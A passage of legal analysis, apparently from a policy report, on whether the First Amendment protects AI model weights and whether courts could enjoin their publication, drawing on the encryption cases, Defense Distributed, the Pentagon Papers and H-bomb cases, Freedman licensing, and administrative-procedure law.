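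## Are weights protected speech? The encryption cases and the arguments since

Nearly every power discussed so far weakens if publishing weights counts as speech. No court has decided whether it does, so lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about computer code. The best-known began in the 1990s, when the government used export controls to stop people from posting encryption software.

### Three encryption cases

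The State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition to keep foreigners from sending messages that American intelligence agencies could not read. Anyone who wanted to send such software abroad or post it online needed a licence.

In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs, but that he needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington assumed without deciding that source code was speech. He upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the disk would let foreigners do, not with any ideas on it, and he noted that Karn could still spread the information in other forms. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1997, after the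 rules on encryption had changed, and never ruled on the First Amendment.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission to publish either. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). It therefore treated the licensing rule as a prior restraint. It found the rule invalid because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let a court review a refusal.

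The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive. It declined to rule on whether compiled object code is protected, although Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying that protection. The Ninth Circuit soon withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the larger panel never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but needed a licence to post the code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges added that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, and that a court must consider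 what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons. Because the rules had just changed, they sent the case back without applying the test, and no court ever decided whether the restriction on Junger was constitutional.

### What "code is speech" leaves out

The encryption cases don't fully establish that "code is speech", though the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, credits its challenge to the encryption rules with helping to do so. Richey only assumed it. The Sixth Circuit's holding covers only source code and binds courts in just four states. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where many leading AI developers are based, but its opinion has no legal force.

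Rozenshtein thinks the *Bernstein* opinion supports a much narrower claim, that something can be speech even though it is code. A court still has to ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the reasoning in *Junger*. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if conveying information were enough, the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

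The padlock comparison matters because researchers learn from weights. Some study the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers, which they can do much better with a copy. But they learn mostly about the model itself.

### Code that copies films and prints guns

In 1999 the publisher Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, on his hacker magazine's website. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans the distribution of such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech but upheld an injunction that forbade him to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. The court used intermediate scrutiny because the injunction targeted the program's ability to decrypt films, regardless of what the code communicated to programmers. The judges also noted that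 anyone in the world could get the program with a click and immediately pass it on.

This is probably the government's best appellate precedent for Case A, since the court approved an order against posting a file because of what the file does when somebody runs it. Unlike in Case A, though, Congress had passed a statute against exactly that kind of tool, and the judge held a full trial before issuing the final injunction.

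Other courts have been at least as willing to let the government regulate software. In 2000 the Second Circuit refused to treat a currency-trading program as speech, because the sellers meant customers to follow its signals mechanically. In 2008 a trial court in Arizona let the government prosecute an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher observe that judges in these cases disagreed about whether software is speech but agreed that the government had good enough reasons to regulate it.

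The longest dispute is about guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. A few days later, after about 100,000 downloads, the State Department told Wilson in a letter that he might need its approval to publish them. He took the files down, but copies stayed on other sites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal 2–1. The majority compared the possible harms without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would only delay the group if it eventually won, whereas files published in the meantime would remain on foreign websites more or less forever, even if it lost. A government lawyer could make nearly the same argument about weights. The government settled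 in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to prevent it, and the Commerce Department eventually took over regulation of the files under the firearms exception to its rule on published material.

In a separate dispute, New Jersey's attorney general had written to Defense Distributed in July 2018, threatening legal action if it kept publishing files for the state's residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. Defense Distributed challenged the law and, after years of argument about which court should hear the case, lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026.

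Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code. But the panel upheld the dismissal of the suit because Defense Distributed had not alleged any of the "indicia of expressiveness" that would show its own files were covered (quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, 2026).

Everytown Law (2026), which supports gun control, presents the ruling as finding no constitutional barrier to regulating gun files. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) says the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and supposed gaps in the record. The foundation was a plaintiff, but I think its description is closer to the decision, because the judges did not hold that gun files can never be speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech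 Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August, and New Jersey's reply was due on 11 September (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In the petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and says the appeals courts now disagree. It is unclear whether the justices have acted on the petition.

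Under the Third Circuit's approach, the developer in Case A would have to describe how people use these particular files to communicate. Arguing that weights are code and code is speech would not be enough.

### Whether it matters that nobody can read weights

The argument about weights became public in early 2024, when the Biden administration asked for comments on openly available models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that courts might find that export controls on weights restrict speech. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models.

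Rozenshtein disagreed, mainly because people cannot read weights. Anyone with basic knowledge of the programming language Python can follow the source code for a small model. But even an expert sees only a list of numbers in the model's weights, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything. People use weights to make a computer produce answers, not to communicate with each other.

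He then considers the objection that raw scientific data is also unreadable but may still count as protected speech. He answers that people mainly use data to describe the world, whereas they mainly use weights to operate a machine. This seems right for most people who download weights, but not for researchers who study models.

Rozenshtein would protect weights in two situations. The first is when a developer posts them as a protest against AI regulation, because the upload itself then carries a message. The government could still restrict the upload for a good reason unrelated to that message. The second is when a restriction would prevent people from using a model at all. The government can't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and he accepts that users of AI models may have a similar right. But he points out that most of them use hosted models and don't need the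 weights.

He developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended California's S.B. 1047. They rely on a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, which asks whether a person meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. They argue that weights fail both parts because no human writes them or can read them. They add that when ChatGPT describes the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, its engineers are not trying to convey that answer, because they probably know nothing about the subject.

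Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think the weights are probably not protected, since nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about weights and describes sharing them as conduct. If this is correct, the government could stop the upload in Case A but would find it much harder to stop the technical paper published with it.

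### Whether weights are made of speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) proposes almost the reverse of Mark and Scher's division. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, says that algorithms are instructions, which courts have usually let the government restrict under intermediate scrutiny. Paradis classes weights as data and argues that those in a language model encode an enormous collection of human writing. Because that writing is speech in the fullest sense, Paradis concludes, a law aimed at the weights should face strict scrutiny.

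Paradis also compares choosing training data to editing. Developers choose what a model learns from and how much each source counts, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if software does much of the work. Paradis sees no good reason to treat the selection of training data differently.

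He also doubts that readability matters. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, but the First Amendment still protects the music and messages they carry. It also protects instrumental music, which has no meaning that a listener could put into words.

I think Paradis is right that unreadable numbers can carry speech. But a disc plays what the musicians recorded, while a model's answer depends on what the user asks, and two users may get opposite answers, so it is hard to name the message that a ban on the weights would suppress. The argument from editing does not need a single message, because an anthology can contain contradictory views and still be its editor's work. But that argument is weaker for the developer's decisions about what the model should refuse to say, because a user who downloads the weights can reverse those decisions, and the government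 in Case A is concerned with the model after somebody has done so.

A developer might also hesitate to tell a court that its weights are made of other people's writing, because AI companies facing copyright suits usually say that their models learn patterns and do not store the works.

Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding has only the protection of ordinary scientific data. A specialised biological design model could therefore be easier to restrict than a general chatbot, even under the theory most favourable to developers.

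### What listeners and users could claim

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, starts instead from the audience's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has often protected. He discusses models' output and does not deal separately with weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a state could not punish a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop if he did not know what was in it, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.

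Barthold concludes that people have a right to receive a model's answers even if no human wrote them. Like Paradis, he also regards a developer's choices about training data and safeguards as editing. Courts have not fully accepted either argument. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway was asked to dismiss a Florida suit over a teenager's suicide because a chatbot's answers were speech. She refused, and doubted that the answers reflected a human's expressive choice. The parties later settled.

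To apply this to weights, a developer would have to show that receiving the answers requires receiving the file. If the same model remains available on the company's servers, the public can still ask it anything the company allows. That is a good reason for the export letter in Case A not to restrict hosted access. But hosted access would not help a hospital that is unwilling to send patient records to another company's computers, or a journalist who wants to ask questions that nobody else can log. A university or small non-profit that publishes a model may also be unable to pay for servers to host it for the public.

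After the June order against Anthropic, EFF argued more broadly that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption, because people need software to speak, organise and create. EFF thought the order especially suspect because the administration had imposed it unilaterally, without clear and fair standards. It also objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. It accepted that the real cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited rules. EFF's argument does not depend on whether anyone can read weights, and it resembles the Ninth Circuit's complaint that officials had too much discretion.

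Vagle, more cautiously, would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights from the start, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher expect weights to have little or no protection, but they also advise policymakers to assume a high level of it.

### A ban aimed at what a model can do

A judge who follows Richey and assumes that weights have some protection would then have to decide whether the government is restricting them because of what they do or what they express. If the concern is what they do, the usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government needed the cards to run the draft, and the law applied to anyone who destroyed one, whatever the reason.

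Imagine that the model in Case A can break into a power company's network with little human help, and that the government forbids the company to publish the weights. The test has four parts:

1. The government must have the power to act. Here it relies on the export-control statute, so all the doubts about whether that statute reaches a public upload apply.
2. The order must further an important interest. Protecting the power supply is plainly important, but the government must also show that the danger is real and that the order would reduce it. If people can already download an equally capable model, the order may achieve very little.
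3. The interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The government can say that it would object just as much if the model carried out the attack without producing a single sentence for a person to read. Emails in which officials complained about the company's politics would undermine this badly.
4. The order must not restrict much more speech than necessary. It covers one model and leaves the company free to publish its research and source code and to offer the model through its own servers. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive option, though a ban on every large model, tested or not, would be harder to defend.

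I expect this order would survive if the evaluation is sound. Salib and his co-authors compare such rules to a ban on open fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They also describe rules that would fail, such as one under which officials rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court similarly assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

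### A ban aimed at what a model says

The result changes if the government objects to the model's answers, as it would if it ordered people not to publish any model that criticises the President. Salib and his co-authors, who doubt that weights are speech, agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The order would be no different for formally applying to a file of numbers, because officials would have targeted the file because of the opinions it produces.

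An order against models that discuss dangerous viruses would single out a subject without taking sides on it. Courts call such a restriction content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The order would almost certainly fail because it would also cover models that explain vaccines or teach biology.

The biological version of Case A is harder than either of these. The government forbids publication because the model gives serious help in making a weapon, and that help consists mostly of explanations that a person reads and follows. This makes it hard to tell whether the ban restricts what the model does or what it says. Mark and Scher seem to recognize this difficulty. They say that preventing a model from producing bioweapon instructions is more like banning conduct than speech, but later accept that tests for biological danger will probably have to judge text by its content.

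The government could not avoid the problem just by using the word "capability". In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the material-support case, it argued that it was regulating conduct and that *O'Brien* applied. The Supreme Court instead applied a more demanding test, because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating a message, but the government still won.

Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, so the argument would be about alternatives. The developer could offer to remove the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, or to delay the release while laboratories that sell synthetic DNA improved their checks on customers. The government would have to explain why these measures would not work. It would have good reason to reject a new set of refusals, since users can strip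 them out. Mark and Scher note that a restriction need not be perfectly tailored to survive, and that *Humanitarian Law Project* did not require proof of an imminent attack. The government might well win with strong evidence, but the outcome is much less predictable than for the hacking model.

If the evaluators compared how well untrained volunteers performed a laboratory task with and without the model, the government should therefore base its order on that comparison. An order based on a list of forbidden questions the model answered would look more like censorship. Relying on the comparison would still raise a free speech problem, though, because the volunteers would have learned from the model's explanations.

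### What no court has decided

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, as Mark and Scher point out, or on whether a language model's answers are. No court has decided whether weights are speech.

Several narrower questions could matter more in Case A. A judge would have to decide whether a test for dangerous capabilities is content-based when the capability is explaining something, and whether access through a company's servers is an adequate substitute for a copy of the model. Courts also have not settled how far the rule against prior restraints, which defeated the government in the Pentagon Papers case, applies when the government wants to stop the publication of a file because of what the file does.

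## Asking a court to stop publication: from the Pentagon Papers to the H-bomb article

No court has settled whether weights are speech, but a judge may still have to decide by Friday whether to forbid the upload in Case A. If the judge treats weights as speech, the government needs an exception to the rule against prior restraints, the strongest in First Amendment law. The Supreme Court refused to make an exception in 1971 for a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial judge made one for a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and his orders kept it out of print for six months.

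### How an emergency order works

The government begins by suing the developer in a federal trial court. It needs a legal claim, preferably one based on a statute that expressly lets courts issue injunctions, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. ECRA does not appear to have an equivalent for an upload that breaks an export rule, so the government would have to ask the court to use its general power to stop unlawful conduct. The Supreme Court accepted a claim of that kind in 1895, against the leaders of a railway strike, but courts traditionally leave crimes to prosecutors and juries.

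The government would ask for two orders. A temporary restraining order stops publication until the judge can hold a hearing on the evidence, and a preliminary injunction then stops it until the end of the trial. Under the federal rules of procedure, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for another 14 days for good reason, or for longer if the defendant agrees.

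To get a preliminary injunction, the government must normally show that it will probably win the case and will suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also considers the harm to the defendant and the public interest. Both sides mostly rely on sworn written statements at this stage. A judge can hear secret evidence in a closed courtroom.

A judge can issue a restraining order without first notifying the defendant, but in 1968 the Supreme Court overturned one against a political rally because officials had made no effort to notify the organisers. In Case A, the government would probably have to phone the company's lawyers before getting an order, and BIS should deliver its export letter before that call.

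An injunction has one advantage over a letter. A developer that ignores the letter can argue at its criminal trial that the letter was unlawful, but that defense usually isn't available to a developer that ignores an injunction, unless the order was plainly invalid, because courts expect people to obey an injunction while they appeal. The injunction also binds the company's employees and anyone who knows about it and helps the company break it, which could include a hosting site or a cloud partner.

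### The Pentagon Papers, day by day

The modern law begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers for printing defamatory material. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent such restraints, but he allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

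Forty years later, the government tried to use that exception against two newspapers. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, had copied a classified 47-volume study of American policy in Vietnam and given it to the New York Times. The table follows the chronology in Kobrick (2019), *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, and adds the hearing times Justice Harlan recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

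| June 1971 | New York Times | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Publishes its first article | |
| 14 | The government sues | |
| 15 | Judge Murray Gurfein grants a restraining order | |
| 18 | Gurfein hears evidence, some of it in private | Publishes its first article; the government sues; Judge Gerhard Gesell refuses a restraining order |
| 19 | Gurfein refuses a preliminary injunction but keeps the restraint in place for an appeal | An appeals court overrules Gesell 2–1 and stops publication |
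| 21 | | Gesell starts a hearing at 8 a.m. and refuses an injunction shortly before 5 p.m. |
| 23 | An appeals court sends the case back for more hearings, 5–3 | An appeals court agrees with Gesell, 7–2 |
| 25 | The Supreme Court takes the case | The Supreme Court takes the case |
| 26 | The justices hear argument | The justices hear argument |
| 30 | The newspaper wins, 6–3 | The newspaper wins, 6–3 |

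The government went from filing its first suit to losing in the Supreme Court in 16 days. Justice Harlan and Chief Justice Burger both dissented. Harlan complained that the briefs had arrived less than two hours before the argument. Burger said that no judge in the case knew all the facts, and he thought the Times had little right to demand such haste after studying the documents for three months.

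Still, the government kept the Times from publishing for 15 days without winning a preliminary injunction, and a delay that long might help an official in Case A.

### What the justices required

In a joint opinion of only a few paragraphs, the Court said little more than that the government had not overcome the presumption against prior restraints. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, so lawyers have to find the standard in those.

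Justice Brennan set the strictest test that the government could still conceivably pass. The government would have to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He applied this test even to a restraining order lasting a few days, and he objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. He suggested that information that would set off a nuclear holocaust might meet the test in peacetime.

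Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". He believed the government was right that some of the documents should not be published, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely do such damage. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage but voted for the newspapers anyway. He added that the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards.

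Justices Black and Douglas would not have allowed any injunction against publishing the news. At the other extreme, Justice Harlan, joined by two others, thought judges should ask only whether the subject fell within the President's foreign-affairs power and whether the responsible department head had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm.

The absence of a statute counted heavily. Every justice in the six-member majority except Brennan mentioned it. White said that the government had failed to justify an injunction, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Marshall based his whole opinion on it. Congress had refused in 1917 to let the President ban the publication of defence information in wartime, and in 1957 it had refused to make disclosing classified information a general crime. Citing the steel seizure case, Marshall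 thought courts should not use injunctions to impose restrictions that Congress had declined to enact.

A statute would not have persuaded Black or Douglas, but if it had persuaded White and Marshall, they and the three dissenters would have given the government a majority. In Case A, this is a good reason for the government to send the export letter before suing, because it can then say it is enforcing a law. The developer would reply that ECRA authorises licences for exports and has no express provision on stopping publication.

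### The H-bomb article

In early 1979, The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons and had worked out the design without access to classified documents. The magazine asked the Energy Department to check his draft for accuracy, and the department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data.

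The government sought an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. Goodale (1979) pointed out at the time, in *'Born Classified'*, that the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

Judge Robert Warren heard both sides on 9 March and granted a restraining order. It covered only the Restricted Data in the article, so the magazine could have published the rest. He planned a second hearing for 16 March but moved it to 26 March because both sides wanted more time to gather evidence. He issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

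In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article, because building one also takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s, who overlooked a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions for about a year.

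The magazine argued that all its information was already public. Warren disagreed, partly because Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts. Warren also thought that selecting and combining scattered facts can create a danger that the separate facts did not.

He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He also saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but later judges could correct the error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

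Warren was reluctant to issue the order. He praised a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists that the two sides settle out of court. The federation had warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Just before he ruled, Warren pleaded for voluntary restraint, but the plea failed, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979).

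Over the next few months, the magazine's supporters found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. On 15 June Warren refused to lift the injunction. By then other people were also working out the design. One of them, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen, described it in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained a restraining order against a student newspaper in California that planned to print the letter, but a newspaper in Madison published it on 16 September.

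The government dropped the case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October without deciding whether Warren had been right (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, 2009).

### Weak precedent, close facts

*Progressive* is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so no other court has to follow it. Its reasoning is also open to attack, because Warren compared how bad the two possible mistakes would be but said much less about how likely they were. A judge who reasons this way could approve almost any restraint if the government describes a large enough disaster. Warren also stretched the word "immediate". A nuclear war can start without warning, as he said, but a country that read the article would still have needed years to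 build a bomb.

Even so, Case A resembles *Progressive* much more than the Pentagon Papers case. The developer made the weights itself and stole nothing from the government. The danger comes from technical help with a weapon, not from revelations about official conduct, and publication could not be undone. The government also learned of the plan before anything was published, whereas the Times had already printed three articles when Gurfein stopped it.

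The main legal difference from the H-bomb case weakens the government's position. The Atomic Energy Act specifically covered nuclear weapon design and authorised injunctions, but Congress has done neither for model weights.

### What the government would have to prove in Case A

If the judge decides that weights are not speech, the government only has to meet the ordinary test for an injunction. A careful judge would probably also ask whether the order could survive if weights are speech, and would look for direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

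**Directness.** The developer would argue that publication doesn't directly cause harm, because someone else must download the weights, remove the safeguards, decide to attack and succeed. Publishing a troopship's sailing date also causes harm only if an enemy acts on it, but in wartime that enemy is known, armed and looking for the ship. The government would have a much stronger case if it could show that particular groups had tried to make a pathogen or break into power companies and had failed because they lacked the skills this model supplies.

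A model that helps with hacking fits the immediacy requirement better than one that helps with biological attacks. Someone could use the hacking model against a power company's network on the evening of the upload. A biological attack would take longer, because the attacker needs materials, equipment and practice. The government's best answer is that Friday is the last time a court can prevent the harm, even if the harm comes a year later. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't match Stewart's wording very well.

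On severity, the government would have a stronger case against the biological model, because an epidemic could kill a great many people. A hacking model could cause anything from stolen passwords to a long power cut, and the government would have to show that the worse outcomes were realistic.

An evaluation of what a model can do can help prove all three, but it doesn't measure what people will do with the model, so the government should file several sworn statements. The evaluators would describe their test and its margin of error, an intelligence official would explain who wants this ability and lacks it, and an engineer would explain why nobody can recall published weights. The head of the responsible department should also sign a statement personally, which would answer Harlan's concern. The company's lawyers will need to see enough of this evidence to respond, if necessary under a secrecy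 order from the court.

With good evidence, the government would have a fair chance of getting a restraining order by Friday. Brennan's test would rule out such an order, but judges in 1971 and 1979 granted short restraints while they looked at the evidence, and an order would delay the developer by perhaps two weeks. A preliminary injunction would be considerably harder to get.

### If similar models are already available

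The developer's strongest argument would be that the public already has an equally capable model. Douglas and White both noted in 1971 that copies of the Pentagon study were already circulating, and White doubted that an injunction would prevent much harm. Warren granted an injunction against the H-bomb article in 1979 because he believed it contained something not already public.

In a hypothetical test, untrained volunteers complete a key laboratory task 5% of the time with an internet search and 30% of the time with the new model. The government could truthfully say that the model makes success six times as likely. But if volunteers succeed 25% of the time with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, stopping the new one prevents an increase of only five percentage points. If they succeed only 8% of the time with the older model, the increase is 22 points and the government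 has a real case.

The evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards from the best available open-weight models, including foreign ones, and test them in the same way. The developer will certainly run these tests too. Closed models matter less to the comparison because their providers can filter answers and shut down dangerous accounts.

The government could also argue that a delay has value even if others will soon catch up. Warren accepted this when he wrote that "time itself may be very important". If a comparable model is likely to appear in three months, software companies could use those months to find and repair the flaws that such models can exploit. It would help the government to ask for an injunction with a fixed end date and tell the judge what it plans to do in the meantime. The end date would also make the injunction a smaller restraint, and so easier to defend.

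### Case C in court

Six hours after the upload, thousands of people already have the files, so the government would have to explain what an order could still achieve. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Marshall cited the old principle that a court will not do a useless thing. The government would also have to keep suing new publishers. After it stopped the Times in June 1971, Ellsberg arranged for other newspapers to get copies, and by the end of the month the government had sued three of them.

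The government's best argument is that a court order could still limit access to weights after they are published, unlike a secret. Readers can remember and repeat a bomb design printed in a newspaper, but a person who hears that a dangerous model exists can't use it without finding and downloading a very large file. If the hosting site has the only fast and trustworthy copy, an order to take it down might keep the model from many people, although the most determined ones would find a mirror.

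The government would need evidence for this from the site itself, such as how many complete downloads there had been and how many accounts had posted copies. If the evidence showed that the weights had not spread beyond the site and its first few thousand users, a judge might order the site to stop distributing them for a few days. By the following week, a judge would probably see little point in such an order.

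### Licensing schemes and the *Freedman* rule

A licensing system can be a prior restraint too, and the Supreme Court has a separate rule for such systems.

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first sending it to Maryland's board of censors. The state agreed that the board would have approved it but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Maryland set no deadline for the board's decision, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to go to court himself. In the one reported case that gave the timing, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

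The Court allowed licensing of films but required three safeguards. The table compares them with what happens when BIS requires a licence for weights.

| What *Freedman* requires | What BIS does |
|---|---|
| The censor must go to court and must prove that the expression is unprotected | The company must apply, often against a presumption of denial, and must sue if it objects |
| Within a short fixed period, the censor must grant the licence or go to court, and any restraint before the court decides must be brief | BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but its rules allow up to 90 if departments disagree, and a refusal has no end date |
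| A court must reach a final decision promptly | ECRA guarantees no prompt hearing and exempts BIS from much of ordinary judicial review |

BIS's licensing process meets none of the requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland*. Its timetable alone would be a problem, because in 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that let officials take 50 to 57 days before going to court. A developer could challenge the process without first applying for a licence, as Freedman did. In its withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the Ninth Circuit majority found similar faults in the encryption rules.

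The government's answer is that *Freedman* may not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the city did not consider what anyone planned to say. The city needed only clear standards and a way for courts to review its decisions. A BIS letter about a model that breaks into computer networks could fit this more lenient rule. A letter about a model that explains how to make a pathogen fits it less well, because officials would be judging the content of the explanations.

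Mark and Scher are more optimistic about the government's chances. They distinguish a ban on publishing research from a licensing system for releasing models, which they call an "administrative prior restraint", and they expect courts to allow the licensing system because its procedures protect developers. That is plausible for a new system that Congress designs with those procedures, but less plausible for a letter that BIS writes overnight under a statute meant for exports.

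BIS could reduce the problem by putting deadlines in the letter. It could promise to decide any application within ten days. It could also promise that, if it refuses, the Justice Department will sue within two more days and accept the burden of proof. If the government missed either deadline, the licence requirement would lapse. This would be one way to provide the First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends, and it would put the government at little disadvantage in Case A if its evidence is good. Officials would have to show that evidence to a judge within two weeks, which Commerce never had to do in its dispute with Anthropic in June.

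## Acting without notice and comment, and surviving review in court

Federal agencies that act in a hurry often lose in court because they skipped public comment or explained their decision badly. Both duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and judges review them. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the APA, so an export order on weights would be harder for a developer to challenge than an order from most other agencies. The developer's lawyers would concentrate on the gaps in that exemption.

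### The ordinary route

An agency that wants to issue a general rule normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. It then answers the important comments and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. If the rule is significant, the President's budget office reviews both the proposal and the final rule before the agency publishes them.

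Mark and Scher put a budget office review at up to 90 days and the comment period at 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule. Two full reviews, 60 days of comments and the 30-day wait add up to 270 days, or about nine months, not counting the time BIS would need to draft the rule and respond to comments.

The APA lets an agency skip the comment period for good cause, when asking for comments would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Judges read this exception narrowly but have allowed it in emergencies. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted rules for revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security threat, which two aviation agencies had issued without asking for comments.

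Case A seems at least as urgent, because the developer could upload the weights during the comment period. The developer would argue that BIS created the emergency itself, since it promised in January 2025 to keep watching open-weight models and then had nearly two years to write a rule. Courts hold that kind of delay against an agency, but the government would probably win this point because Tuesday's test result is a new fact.

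The APA also exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". The State Department and the Treasury often rely on this exemption for rules on arms exports and sanctions. Mark and Scher think rules on AI could fall under it too, but courts disagree about how far it extends. In litigation over a 2018 asylum rule, the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence that public comment would have caused undesirable international consequences. BIS might struggle to show that for a rule on an American company's weights.

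Calling a rule "interim final" gives an agency no extra power, so the agency still needs a legal reason for taking comments only afterwards.

### What ECRA removes and what it leaves

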